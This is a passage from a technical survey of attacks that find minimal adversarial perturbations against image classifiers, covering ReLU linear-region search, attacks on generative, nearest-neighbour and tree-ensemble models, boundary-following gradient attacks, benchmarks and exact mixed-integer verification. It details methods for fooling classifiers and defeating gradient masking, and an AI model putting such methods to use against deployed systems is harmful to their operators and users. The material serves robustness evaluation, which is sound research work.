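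Solving for the minimum inside linear regions is immune to some kinds of gradient masking. A saturated softmax has no effect because the constraints use logits. The method also needs no step size for updating the image, whereas PGD can fail if its steps are too long or too short.

A plateau is harder to deal with because, if the logits are flat around the original image, the region there contains no boundary and the search has to find a useful region elsewhere. The 2019 version can do this because it starts with the closest training images from several rival classes and moves each towards the original until just before the label changes back. Even so, the random sampling can miss a small region that contains the true minimum. Unlike GeoCert, the attack can't prove that it has found the smallest perturbation.

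### Networks the method cannot handle

The approach requires the network to be exactly affine within each region. It also works with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of zero, because that function is piecewise linear too. It does not work with sigmoids, other smooth activation functions or the softmax in a transformer's attention layers.

The large residual networks divided each image by the standard deviation of its own pixels, which is not an affine operation, so Croce and colleagues had to replace this with division by a constant, 0.21. They report that the change didn't affect the classifier's performance. Such a substitution is harmless only if the two networks behave almost identically, so an attacker should check the final perturbation on the original network.

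The amount of computation also depends on the number of classes and the size of the image. Each rival class needs its own quadratic program in each region, so Croce and Hein searched only one rival class on their deeper networks. In the later comparison with FAB, they did not run the region search on a reduced version of ImageNet because it hardly scales to models of that size.

Other researchers have searched directly over activation patterns, meaning which neurons are active, instead of sampling images. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* describes BaB-Attack, which divides the patterns into groups, uses fast bounds on a GPU to pick the most promising groups, and guides its search with near misses from attacks that need less computation. The paper tests it on images where both PGD with 500 restarts and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks,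 had failed. In a talk on the method, Zhang reported that it was faster than a general-purpose solver and often found more adversarial examples.

*Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) describes a method that requires less computation. It keeps gradient descent but adds a term that accounts for the activation pattern. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, its success rate was 27.9 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for PGD. On ordinary networks, the two methods had about the same success rate.

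Recent work on a related problem suggests that finding the exact optimum in each region becomes a poor use of time as networks grow. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, looked for the input that maximises a ReLU network's output. One method they tested, LP Walk, solves a linear program in the current region, then moves slightly past the solution in the same direction to enter the next region, so it doesn't have to choose among all the regions that meet at the solution. They compared it with gradient steps, which take much less computation, on 36 network sizes, giving each run up to two hours. LP Walk did better on the smallest networks but worse on the larger ones.

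On deep networks, Tong and colleagues' best method used the linear regions only to set the length of its steps. It calculates how far it can move in the gradient direction before a neuron switches, and takes a longer step if the planned one would cross too few regions. These results come from networks with random, untrained weights, and the task was to maximise an output rather than minimise a distance. But they fit Croce and colleagues' experience, in which replacing exact solutions with rough ones was a large part of why the attack could scale.

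Region-based attacks do not seem to have spread to transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) shows that transformers can approximate piecewise-linear functions whose number of regions grows exponentially with depth. This result concerns what transformers can represent, and doesn't give an attacker exact regions to solve in a trained one. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses ReLUs to analyze transformers, but it does so to prove that no perturbation within a given distance changes the output, not to find the smallest one that does.

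*MoCo-EA* (2026) introduces an attack that connects known adversarial perturbations by curved paths, and it gives a geometric reason for searching near a perturbation that already works. Neighbouring linear regions share a facet and the network's output is continuous across it, so a misclassified area can extend through many regions instead of forming isolated pockets. This argument is only plausible, and it covers only ReLU networks. The paper leaves other architectures for future work.

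## Attacks built for generative classifiers, decision trees and nearest neighbours

The region search works because ReLU networks are piecewise affine, but attackers can also use the structures of other classifiers. Schott and colleagues' digit classifier, ABS, compares an image with images it generates of each digit. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares the image with stored examples, and a decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to single pixels. Ordinary backpropagation gives no useful gradient for any of these classifiers.

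### How ABS classifies an image

ABS contains one variational autoencoder (VAE) for each digit. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent vector z, and a decoder G, which turns z back into an image. Each VAE was trained only on images of its digit, so the decoder for 3s can produce many kinds of 3 but should be bad at producing a 5.

To classify an image x, ABS searches for the latent vector that explains it best under each digit. Leaving out a constant, the score of digit c is

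ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) − K(z) ],

where σ is a fixed number and K(z) is a penalty for unusual latent vectors. The label is the digit with the highest score. For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random latent vectors and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps, so a single classification takes 80,000 drawings and 500 gradient steps. The encoder would be much faster, but it is a neural network that small perturbations could fool, so Schott and colleagues use it only in training. The model's accuracy on unperturbed images is 99 per cent.

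An attacker can't simply backpropagate through this search. Choosing the best of 8,000 random points is a discrete step with no derivative, and the derivatives can vanish over the 50 gradient steps that follow. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of gradients might give their model an unfair advantage.

In principle, the attacker can get around this by treating z as fixed when differentiating with respect to the image, because at the best z, a tiny change to z has no first-order effect on the score. The gradient of ℓ_c is then (G_c(z_c) − x)/σ², where z_c is the best latent vector for digit c. This holds only where the search has found the true optimum and no other latent vector scores equally well.

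### Latent Descent

Schott and colleagues designed an attack for ABS called Latent Descent. It repeats two steps:

1. Run the latent search on the current image and find the likeliest wrong digit, c.
2. Move the image 1 per cent of the way towards that digit's reconstruction, G_c(z_c).

If the reconstruction stayed the same, the image would be halfway to it after 69 steps. Once the label changes, a ten-step binary search finds where in the last move it changed. A second binary search, along the line back to the original image, then shortens the perturbation.

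The table compares the median L2 distances found by Latent Descent and other attacks on ABS and four other MNIST classifiers. The Binary models first round each pixel to black or white.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Binary network | Nearest neighbour | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a surrogate | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
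| DeepFool, backpropagated gradients | 1.2 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Latent Descent | – | – | – | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Best of all attacks on each image | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

On ABS, the tailored attack, Latent Descent, did slightly worse than the label-only Boundary Attack, and DeepFool with estimated gradients beat both. On Binary ABS, Latent Descent's median perturbation was twice the best result from all attacks combined.

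The direction of its steps probably explains this. To change the label from y to c, the attacker has to raise ℓ_c relative to ℓ_y. By the formula above, the gradient of ℓ_c − ℓ_y is (G_c(z_c) − G_y(z_y))/σ², which points from the reconstruction for y to the reconstruction for c. Latent Descent instead moves from the image towards G_c(z_c). The two directions match only if the image is identical to its own reconstruction, G_y(z_y), and VAE reconstructions tend to be blurry. Part of Latent Descent's perturbation therefore erases details of the handwriting that neither reconstruction contains.

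DeepFool avoids this mistake because it estimates the gradient from the scores of both digits. But each estimate takes 784 queries, or about 63 million drawings if every query runs the full search. Latent Descent needs only one search per step.

### Later evaluations of ABS

*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) describes an inversion attack that found smaller perturbations than a version of Latent Descent did. The attack first runs the latent search to the end, then takes five gradient steps backwards from the solution and five forwards again. It differentiates through only the five forward steps to find how the best latent vector shifts when the image changes, which avoids the long chain that makes derivatives vanish. The attack starts once from the original image and once from a misclassified image that the decoder can generate exactly,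 and keeps the smaller perturbation.

The table gives average L2 distances for ABS models with latent vectors of different lengths.

| Numbers in the latent vector | Latent Descent version | Inversion attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.16 | 4.85 |
| 16 | 5.65 | 4.14 |
| 32 | 5.34 | 3.90 |

The new perturbations are 21 to 27 per cent shorter, which confirms that Latent Descent can miss the minimum by a wide margin. These distances can't be compared with the 2.7 and 2.3 above, because Chen and colleagues trained their own models to distinguish only 3s from 5s and used pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance. Their attack weakens the original claim, but they still conclude that ABS is about as robust as adversarial training.

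Their explanation for the improvement may be incomplete. Tracking the latent vector matters for DefenseGAN, another defence they attacked, because DefenseGAN passes the reconstruction to a separate classifier. ABS classifies by the same score that its search maximises, so at the optimum a shift in z should have no first-order effect on that score. The second starting point or a better direction may account for more of the gain. Chen and colleagues also observed that the older attack's images were blurry, as one would expect if the attack erases detail.

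Models with longer latent vectors were less robust because their decoders became too flexible. With a latent vector of 32 numbers, the VAE for one digit could reconstruct images of the other. The Berkeley thesis *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification* calls this problem out-of-domain reconstruction and reports a remedy that extends generative classifiers from digits to structured colour images. The original ABS did not extend well, reaching only 54 per cent accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10.

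Another criticism is that ABS may be too insensitive to some changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that turn one digit into another for people but not for the model. They used training images of other digits, rotated and shifted to line up with the original, and asked 40 people to label the results. Among the images that people now read as a different digit, at an L-infinity limit of 0.4, Binary ABS agreed with people on 8 per cent, ABS on 18 per cent and an ordinary network on 51 per cent.

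This makes a large minimal adversarial perturbation weaker evidence of robustness, though it doesn't make the perturbation any smaller. Binary ABS had a robust accuracy of 60 per cent at 0.4, but that figure counts the old label as correct even where a person would change it.

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) is more favourable to ABS. It tested models on 100 ordinary digits and 720 synthetic ones that were each designed to make two models disagree. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. ABS predicted their ratings better than any other model tested, but not as well as other people's ratings did. On the ordinary digits alone, ABS did worse than the standard discriminative networks.

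Some later comparisons reuse earlier figures, so they provide no new evidence about perturbation size. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for example, copies its ABS figures from Schott and colleagues and describes them as upper bounds on robustness.

### Exact minima for nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the closest training image. It resembles ABS, with stored pictures in place of the images its decoders generate, and an attacker can make the same mistake of moving straight towards a picture from another class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed that the minimal perturbation need not lie on such a line, and that perturbations along the line can be arbitrarily far from minimal. According to them, earlier work had assumed that the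 minimal perturbation must lie there.

The inputs closest to one particular training image form its Voronoi cell. The boundary between two neighbouring cells is flat, because it consists of points equally far from two training images. For each training image xⱼ with a different label, the attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to ‖x + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − xᵢ‖² for every training image xᵢ of the original class.

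Multiplying out both sides cancels the squared terms in δ and makes each constraint linear. For L2, this gives quadratic programs like the ones for ReLU regions, but only one per training image of another class rather than one per activation pattern. An attacker can therefore find the exact minimum in polynomial time.

Suppose the original input is (0, 0), its class has training points at (3, 0) and (−1, 2), and the other class has one at (3, 2). A point is at least as close to (3, 2) as to (3, 0) if its second coordinate is at least 1, and at least as close to (3, 2) as to (−1, 2) if its first coordinate is at least 1. The nearest point that meets both conditions is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. Moving straight towards (3, 2) reaches its cell at (1.5, 1), at a distance of 1.80, which is 27 per cent farther.

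In the example, each of the two boundaries is at distance 1 from the original input, so no perturbation shorter than 1 can succeed. Wang and colleagues use lower bounds like this to discard most of the quadratic programs without solving them. On MNIST, about 54,000 training images have a different label from the image under attack, but after sorting these by distance and applying the bounds, only 2.5 programs per image remained on average. Their solver is also fast because only about 50 of the 7,600 constraints matter at the solution.

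They tested 100 MNIST images that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Method | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Lower bound without solving any program | 1.370 |
| Exact minimum | 1.491 |
| Ten quadratic programs | 1.491 |
| One quadratic program | 1.530 |
| Gradient-based attack on a smoothed copy | 1.616 |
| Best of ten straight lines | 1.755 |
| One straight line | 1.851 |

The exact method took about 1.8 seconds per image, against 1.5 seconds for the single straight line.

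These results allow a rare check on the earlier table. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, Schott and colleagues' combined attacks had a median distance of 1.5, almost the same as the exact mean. The Boundary Attack alone had a median of 2.9, about twice as far. The comparison is rough because it compares a median with a mean on different images, but it suggests that combining many attacks came close to the minimum here, while the label-only attack did not.

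The method becomes much harder when the classifier takes a vote among the K closest training images. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) notes that the number of cells to check grows exponentially with K, so attackers can check only a few nearby ones. For classifiers distinguishing 0s from 8s, Wang and colleagues bounded the mean L2 distance between 2.27 and 2.49 for K = 1, but only between 2.18 and 3.79 for K = 9. The quadratic programs also fail if a neural network processes the images before the comparison, because constraints that are linear in the network's output are not linear in the pixels.

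### Models that round each pixel

The two Binary models in the table from Schott and colleagues turn every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. After attacking such a model, the attacker can shrink the perturbation without another query by restoring every pixel that has not crossed the threshold to its original value and moving every pixel that has crossed it back to the threshold. For example, a pixel that went from 0.1 to 0.4 returns to 0.1, and one that went from 0.1 to 0.8 drops to 0.5. A pixel that went from white to black has to stay just below 0.5. The black-and-white image does not change, so neither does the label. No smaller perturbation produces that black-and-white image, whatever the norm.

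Schott and colleagues applied this clean-up to every attack on the Binary models, so the Boundary Attack's median of 3.3 on the Binary network already includes it. Flipping a fully black or white pixel takes a change of 0.5, so an L2 distance of 3.3 corresponds to about 44 flipped pixels, and DeepFool's 1.0 to four.

The label-only search does so badly because the decision boundary has corners. Suppose the wrong label depends on ten originally black pixels all staying at or above 0.5, and the walk has brought each of them down to that threshold. Random noise lowers each pixel with probability one half, so only one sideways step in 1,024 keeps the wrong label. Smaller steps help on a curved boundary, which is nearly flat at close range, but not at a corner, which has the same shape at every scale. The walk therefore stops with far more flipped pixels than necessary.

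DeepFool used straight-through gradients, which indicate the pixels that affect the logits most. It changes each pixel in proportion to its derivative, so the most influential pixels tend to cross the threshold first. The clean-up then removes the changes to pixels that did not cross it. Estimated gradients also worked, presumably because Schott and colleagues tried several step sizes, including some large enough to flip a pixel.

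Rounding made the network more robust to L-infinity perturbations but less robust to L2 perturbations. The median L-infinity distance rose from 0.08 to 0.34 because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white and need a large change to flip. The Madry MNIST network has the same median. The median L2 distance fell from 1.1 to 0.9. Under the Boundary Attack alone, it rose from 1.2 to 3.3, so an evaluator who ran no other attack would have concluded that rounding nearly tripled the network's robustness.

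### Leaf boxes in decision trees

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature, such as a pixel's brightness, with a fixed threshold and sends the input left or right. The input ends at a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and in a two-class problem the sign of the sum gives the label. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, so the output is constant over large areas and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

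Consider one tree with two features, a and b. It outputs +1 if a is above 5. Otherwise, it outputs +1 if b is above 2 and −1 if not. The original input, (0, 0), is classified as −1. An attacker who starts just past (5, 0) has a misclassified input at a distance of 5. Every misclassified point nearby is at least as far away, so a walk along the boundary gets stuck. To reach (0, 2), at a distance of 2, it would first have to go up to (5, 2), at a distance of 5.39. An attacker who knows the tree can switch straight to the other positive leaf and calculate the nearest point in its box, which is just past (0, 2).

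Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find the exact minimum with a mixed-integer linear program. For this tree, let p be 1 if a is above 5 and 0 otherwise, and let q do the same for b and 2. The squared L2 distance is 25p + 4q. The variables l₁, l₂ and l₃ record which leaf the input reaches:

minimise 25p + 4q, subject to l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1, l₁ = p, l₂ ≤ q, l₃ ≤ 1 − q and l₁ + l₂ − l₃ > 0.

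The last condition makes the output positive. The solution is p = 0 and q = 1, with a squared distance of 4. In a full ensemble, extra constraints keep the tests consistent, so that a feature above 7 also counts as above 5.

Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete for ensembles, again by encoding 3SAT. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and a large negative number otherwise, so the sum is positive only if every clause holds. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that the exact attack takes up to an hour per example, which is too slow for adversarial training.

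*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) introduced a faster method, the Leaf Tuple attack. The attack starts from a misclassified input and records the leaf it reaches in each tree. The overlap of these leaves' boxes is itself a box, and the point in it nearest to the original input is easy to find one feature at a time. The attack then tries replacing one leaf with another from the same tree whose box still overlaps all the others. It keeps the misclassified combination nearest to the original input and repeats until no replacement brings it closer.

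Only trees whose boxes touch the current nearest point can help, so the attack skips the rest. On an MNIST model with 400 trees, it considered about 368 combinations per step and stopped after about 159 steps. It can still end in a local minimum, because a better combination may require changing several leaves at once.

The table gives average distances on boosted trees for MNIST, with and without robust training. Cube is a score-based attack that changes a few random features at a time. It targets L-infinity, so the L2 comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

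| Attack | Ordinary, L-infinity | Ordinary, L2 | Robust, L-infinity | Robust, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.195 | 1.20 | 0.513 | 3.08 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 1.45 | 0.389 | 3.04 |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.310 | 0.296 | 1.33 |
| Leaf Tuple | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.290 | 0.932 |
| Exact minimum | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.270 | 0.670 |

On the ordinary model, the label-only attacks found L2 perturbations about 30 times as long as the minimum. They also misjudged how much robust training helped. Judging by Sign-OPT, it made the L2 distance 2.6 times as long, but the exact minimum became about 16 times as long. (The exact averages sometimes cover fewer images, because the solver is so slow.)

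The Leaf Tuple attack came much closer, though its L-infinity perturbations on the ordinary model were still about twice the minimum. It took 0.24 seconds per image on that model, while the exact solver took 375 seconds. On HIGGS, a large particle-physics dataset, the attack matched the exact L-infinity average of 0.004 and took 0.04 seconds per example, compared with 52 minutes for the solver.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the Leaf Tuple attack on random forests, using 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The attack's average L2 distance matched the exact minimum to three decimal places on both datasets.

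## Following the boundary with gradients

The Boundary Attack uses most of its queries on random steps that fail. An attacker who has the model's weights can avoid this, because the gradient at a boundary point gives the boundary's local orientation. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that also starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the boundary, but calculates each step instead of drawing it at random. Later papers call this the Brendel–Bethge attack.

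### One step of the attack

In the original experiments, the attack starts from the nearest dataset image that the model labels differently from the original image x. It then finds the boundary with a binary search of at most ten steps between the two images.

Let a be the current point and m(a) its margin (the original class's logit minus the largest other), which is zero on the boundary and negative on the misclassified side. Let b be the gradient of m at a. The attack chooses the step δ by solving

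minimise ‖a + δ − x‖, subject to

b·δ = −m(a),

‖δ‖₂² ≤ r,

0 ≤ aᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

The quantity to minimise is the new distance from x, in whichever norm the attacker cares about.

The first constraint keeps the point on the boundary. Close to a, the margin is approximately m(a) + b·δ, and the constraint sets this to zero. It also corrects any drift from the previous step. (The paper prints the constraint without the minus sign, which would push the point farther from the boundary.)

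The second constraint is the trust region, which limits the step's length to √r because the flat approximation is accurate only near the current point. If the boundary has radius of curvature R, a sideways step of length s misses it by about s²/(2R), so halving the step cuts the error to a quarter.

The third constraint keeps the image valid. Clipping the pixels afterwards would be simpler, but it could move the point off the plane.

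For L2, when a is on the boundary and no pixel is at its limit, the solution is the vector from a to x with its component along b removed, shortened to length √r if it is longer. On a flat boundary at distance 0.5 from x, an attack that starts at distance 10 from x and moves a distance of 1 per step reaches the nearest point in ten steps. Each step requires one prediction and one gradient.

### Why gradients near the boundary can be more useful

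Softmax saturation can't hide the gradient on the boundary, because the top two classes have equal probabilities there and neither can exceed one half. (The Brendel–Bethge attack uses differences between logits, so it avoids this problem everywhere.)

Plateaus are a better reason to stay near the boundary. Even if the logits are flat around x, they must change somewhere before the label can change. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) similarly attributes vanishingly small gradients to regions far from the boundary, where the network's output has converged.

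The earlier example with two ReLUs shows the benefit. Its margin is m = 2 − relu(x₁) − 3·relu(x₂ − 1). Following the gradient from the original input, (0.5, 0.5), gave a perturbation of length 1.5 instead of 0.949. Suppose the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from (0.5, 3). The binary search stops at (0.5, 1.5), where both ReLUs are active and the gradient is (−1, −3). The point nearest to the original on the linearized boundary is (0.8, 1.4), which is the true minimum. The attack reaches it in one step if the trust region allows a step of length 0.32.

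However, the result depends on the starting point. From (3, 0.5), the binary search stops at (2, 0.5), which is already the nearest point on its own plane, so the attack stays at distance 1.5. Trying several starting points reduces this risk.

### When the boundary's gradient misleads

Gradients at the boundary can also be useless. If the margin is m = 1 − x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂) and the original input is (0, 0), the boundary stays within 0.01 of the line x₁ = 1, so the minimal perturbation has length about 1. But the gradient is (−1, 10 cos(1000x₂)), and at about 94 per cent of boundary points its x₂ component, which comes from the sine term, is larger in magnitude than its x₁ component.

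At the boundary point where x₂ = 3, the gradient is roughly (−1, −9.8). The attack should move along the line towards x₂ = 0. Instead, a step of length 0.1 takes it from x₁ = 1.0 to x₁ = 0.9, back among the correctly classified inputs. A trust region small enough to follow the ripples doesn't help, because each ripple along the way contains a local minimum. Comparing labels 0.1 away from the boundary would give an attacker almost exactly the right direction.

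If a model rounds its inputs, the gradient is zero at the boundary too, so there is no plane to follow.

The boundaries of ordinary networks also bend, though less extremely. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that the boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks curve more at points between an image and its adversarial example than at points between two test images. The flat approximation may therefore get worse as the attack approaches the minimum. They also found that adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

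### Results against tuned rivals

Brendel and colleagues tuned the rival attacks' hyperparameters extensively. They tried up to 96 settings for Carlini–Wagner, repeated each run five times, and kept the best result for each image. The rivals also included DDN (decoupling direction and norm) and PGD with the Adam optimiser. DDN takes a gradient step, rescales the perturbation to a set length, then shortens that length after a success or increases it after a failure.

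The table gives untargeted results on 1,000 images per model. The L-infinity columns show percentage accuracy under attack, at a different threshold for each model, and the L2 columns show median distances. Logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training, tested here on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Model | L-infinity: PGD | PGD with Adam | Brendel–Bethge | L2: Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
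|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provably trained, MNIST | 76.5 | 72.5 | 69.5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Distilled, MNIST | 32.1 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Logit pairing, ImageNet | 53.3 | 53.5 | 42.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 51.0 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The new attack was at least as good as the other attacks in every row. On the provably trained network, its L2 perturbations were 17 per cent shorter than DDN's and 42 per cent shorter than Carlini–Wagner's, but on the distilled and adversarially trained networks, the differences were negligible.

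The 14-point gain over PGD on ResNet-50 was measured at a threshold of 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Saving the image in that format would erase most such perturbations, so the gain is evidence about the quality of the search, not about a practical threat. Part of the gain may also come from the loss rather than the path along the boundary, because PGD followed the cross-entropy while the new attack followed logit differences.

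Gains were larger under L0, where the competing attacks were weak. On the distilled network, the new attack changed a median of 6 pixels, compared with 65 for an older attack that picks pixels by their influence on the output. Among the targeted attacks, the new one did worse than another only once, on the logit-pairing network under L-infinity, where it reduced accuracy to 0.9 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for PGD with Adam.

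It was also fast, generally needing 10 to 20 queries under L2 to get close to its final distance, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred. Changing the trust region's size by a factor of 100 worsened the results by less than 15 per cent, whereas changing Carlini–Wagner's learning rate by a factor of ten worsened its results by almost 50 per cent.

### FAB starts from the original image

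FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack that outperformed the region search, also uses a local plane but needs no misclassified starting point. At its current point y, it approximates the boundary with each rival class by a plane and picks the nearest plane. It then finds the valid points on that plane closest to y and to the original input x, and moves to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly. The point closest to x gets a weight of at most 0.1, which pulls the search towards x without relying too much on a plane calculated at y. If the new point is misclassified, FAB moves it 10 per cent of the way back to x and continues.

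In the two-ReLU example, FAB's first run would settle at distance 1.5, because it starts where the gradient has no x₂ component. Its restarts begin in random directions, at half the best distance found so far. About a quarter of them would land where x₂ is above 1 and the gradient includes the steeper slope.

FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, because the margin and its gradient scale by the same factor. Croce and Hein illustrate the benefit with a published CIFAR-10 defence that produces very large logits. At an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the defence kept 90.2 per cent accuracy under PGD. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9 per cent, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5 per cent. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3 per cent without any adjustment.

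Their conclusion that FAB is robust to gradient masking is too broad. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best results from all of them combined. One of the CIFAR-10 networks used k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the output jumps when the set of kept activations changes. On this network, FAB scored about 1 per cent under both L2 and L-infinity, while APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, scored 96 per cent. FAB changed the label of more than 93 per cent of the images, so its perturbations must have been far larger than necessary.

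This is probably because FAB estimates both the direction and the distance to the boundary from the local gradient. DeepFool does the same and also scored about 1 per cent. DDN, which uses only the gradient's direction and sets the perturbation's length separately, scored 83 per cent under L2.

### FMN drops the inner optimisation

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, replaced the calculated step along the boundary with a simpler method, FMN. It alternates between two updates:

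1. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin, then pull the perturbation back inside a size limit ε and clip the pixels.
2. Reduce ε if the image is misclassified. Otherwise, increase it.

Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets ε from the estimated distance to the boundary. After that, it changes ε by a percentage that shrinks over time, so the image moves back and forth across the boundary in smaller and smaller steps. FMN can start from x or, like the Brendel–Bethge attack, from a misclassified image followed by a ten-step binary search.

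The table gives median L2 distances after 1,000 queries, using the best settings for each image. On one network, Carlini–Wagner found too few adversarial examples to have a median.

| Network | FAB | Carlini–Wagner | Brendel–Bethge | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, trained for L2 | 2.62 | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| MNIST, provably trained | 2.97 | – | 1.61 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
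| CIFAR-10, trained for L-infinity | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Most of these differences are small. The exception is on the provably trained network, which is not the one used in the 2019 tests. There, the Brendel–Bethge attack's perturbations were twice as long as DDN's. Under L0, the attack changed a median of 94 pixels on this network, while FMN needed only 5. Under L-infinity, it slightly beat FMN on the same network, with perturbations of size 0.402 against 0.404. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN's first steps.

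The Brendel–Bethge attack was also more sensitive to its settings than the 2019 tests suggested. With one configuration for all images, its median L2 distance on the CIFAR-10 network trained for L-infinity rose from 0.63 to 0.86, while FMN's rose from 0.61 to 0.67. The Brendel–Bethge attack's inner optimisation added little time under L2, but under L-infinity each query took 61 milliseconds, compared with 25 for FMN.

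FMN's performance still depends on its settings. In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) improved FMN's results on several robust models by automating the choice of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule.

### Which gradient attacks do best now

No single attack performs best under every norm. The table shows the highest-ranked attacks in AttackBench and the main attacks in the ensembles that Scionis and colleagues built in 2026. They built each ensemble by choosing how many forward and backward passes to give each attack.

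| Norm | AttackBench, CIFAR-10 | AttackBench, ImageNet | Main attacks in the 2026 ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | σ-zero | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD | APGD | APGD-min |
| L2 | DDN and APGD | DDN | PDGD, ALMA and APGD-min |
| L-infinity | APGD, targeted | APGD, targeted | APGD-min and PDPGD |

σ-zero replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation that has a gradient. PDGD, PDPGD and ALMA balance a small perturbation against misclassification, as Carlini–Wagner does, but adjust the balance during the run instead of starting again with a new constant. APGD-min combines APGD's steps with a size limit that shrinks and grows as in FMN.

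Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, so its magnitude doesn't affect the step size. The choice of loss can matter as much. On ImageNet under L2, APGD's original code with cross-entropy loss scored 36 per cent, while another library's version with a logit-based loss scored 96 per cent.

The Brendel–Bethge attack ranked near the bottom of AttackBench, mostly because it failed to start. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 5.4 per cent of images under L2 without computing any gradients, so the network almost certainly misclassified those images before any perturbation. Cinà and colleagues found that the original code crashes unless every image has a misclassified starting point. On the one CIFAR-10 network where the attack ran properly on most images, it succeeded on 92 per cent under L-infinity and scored 91, so the perturbations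 it found must have been close to the best.

With 12,000 passes per image, the 2026 ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack across the whole range of perturbation sizes on 12 of 13 new models under L2, all 13 under L1 and 10 under L-infinity. Measured only at the usual L-infinity threshold, AutoAttack was still stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Scionis and colleagues did not include the Brendel–Bethge attack among the candidates, so it is unclear whether a working version would still improve on these results.

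## How to tell whether a perturbation is close to minimal

Comparing attacks shows which one found the smallest perturbation, but not how much smaller the true minimum is. Finding that out requires an exact solution or a lower bound. Without either, an evaluator has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether an attack still improves when it runs longer.

### A ReLU as a binary variable

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used such programs to find minimal perturbations of ReLU networks. Suppose a neuron's incoming sum z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Four linear constraints and one variable a, which must be 0 or 1, then describe its output y:

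y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to equal 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, so a indicates whether the neuron is active. These constraints, together with the affine equations between layers, describe the network exactly. The solver minimises the distance from the original image, subject to the label changing. This objective is linear for L1 and L-infinity and quadratic for L2.

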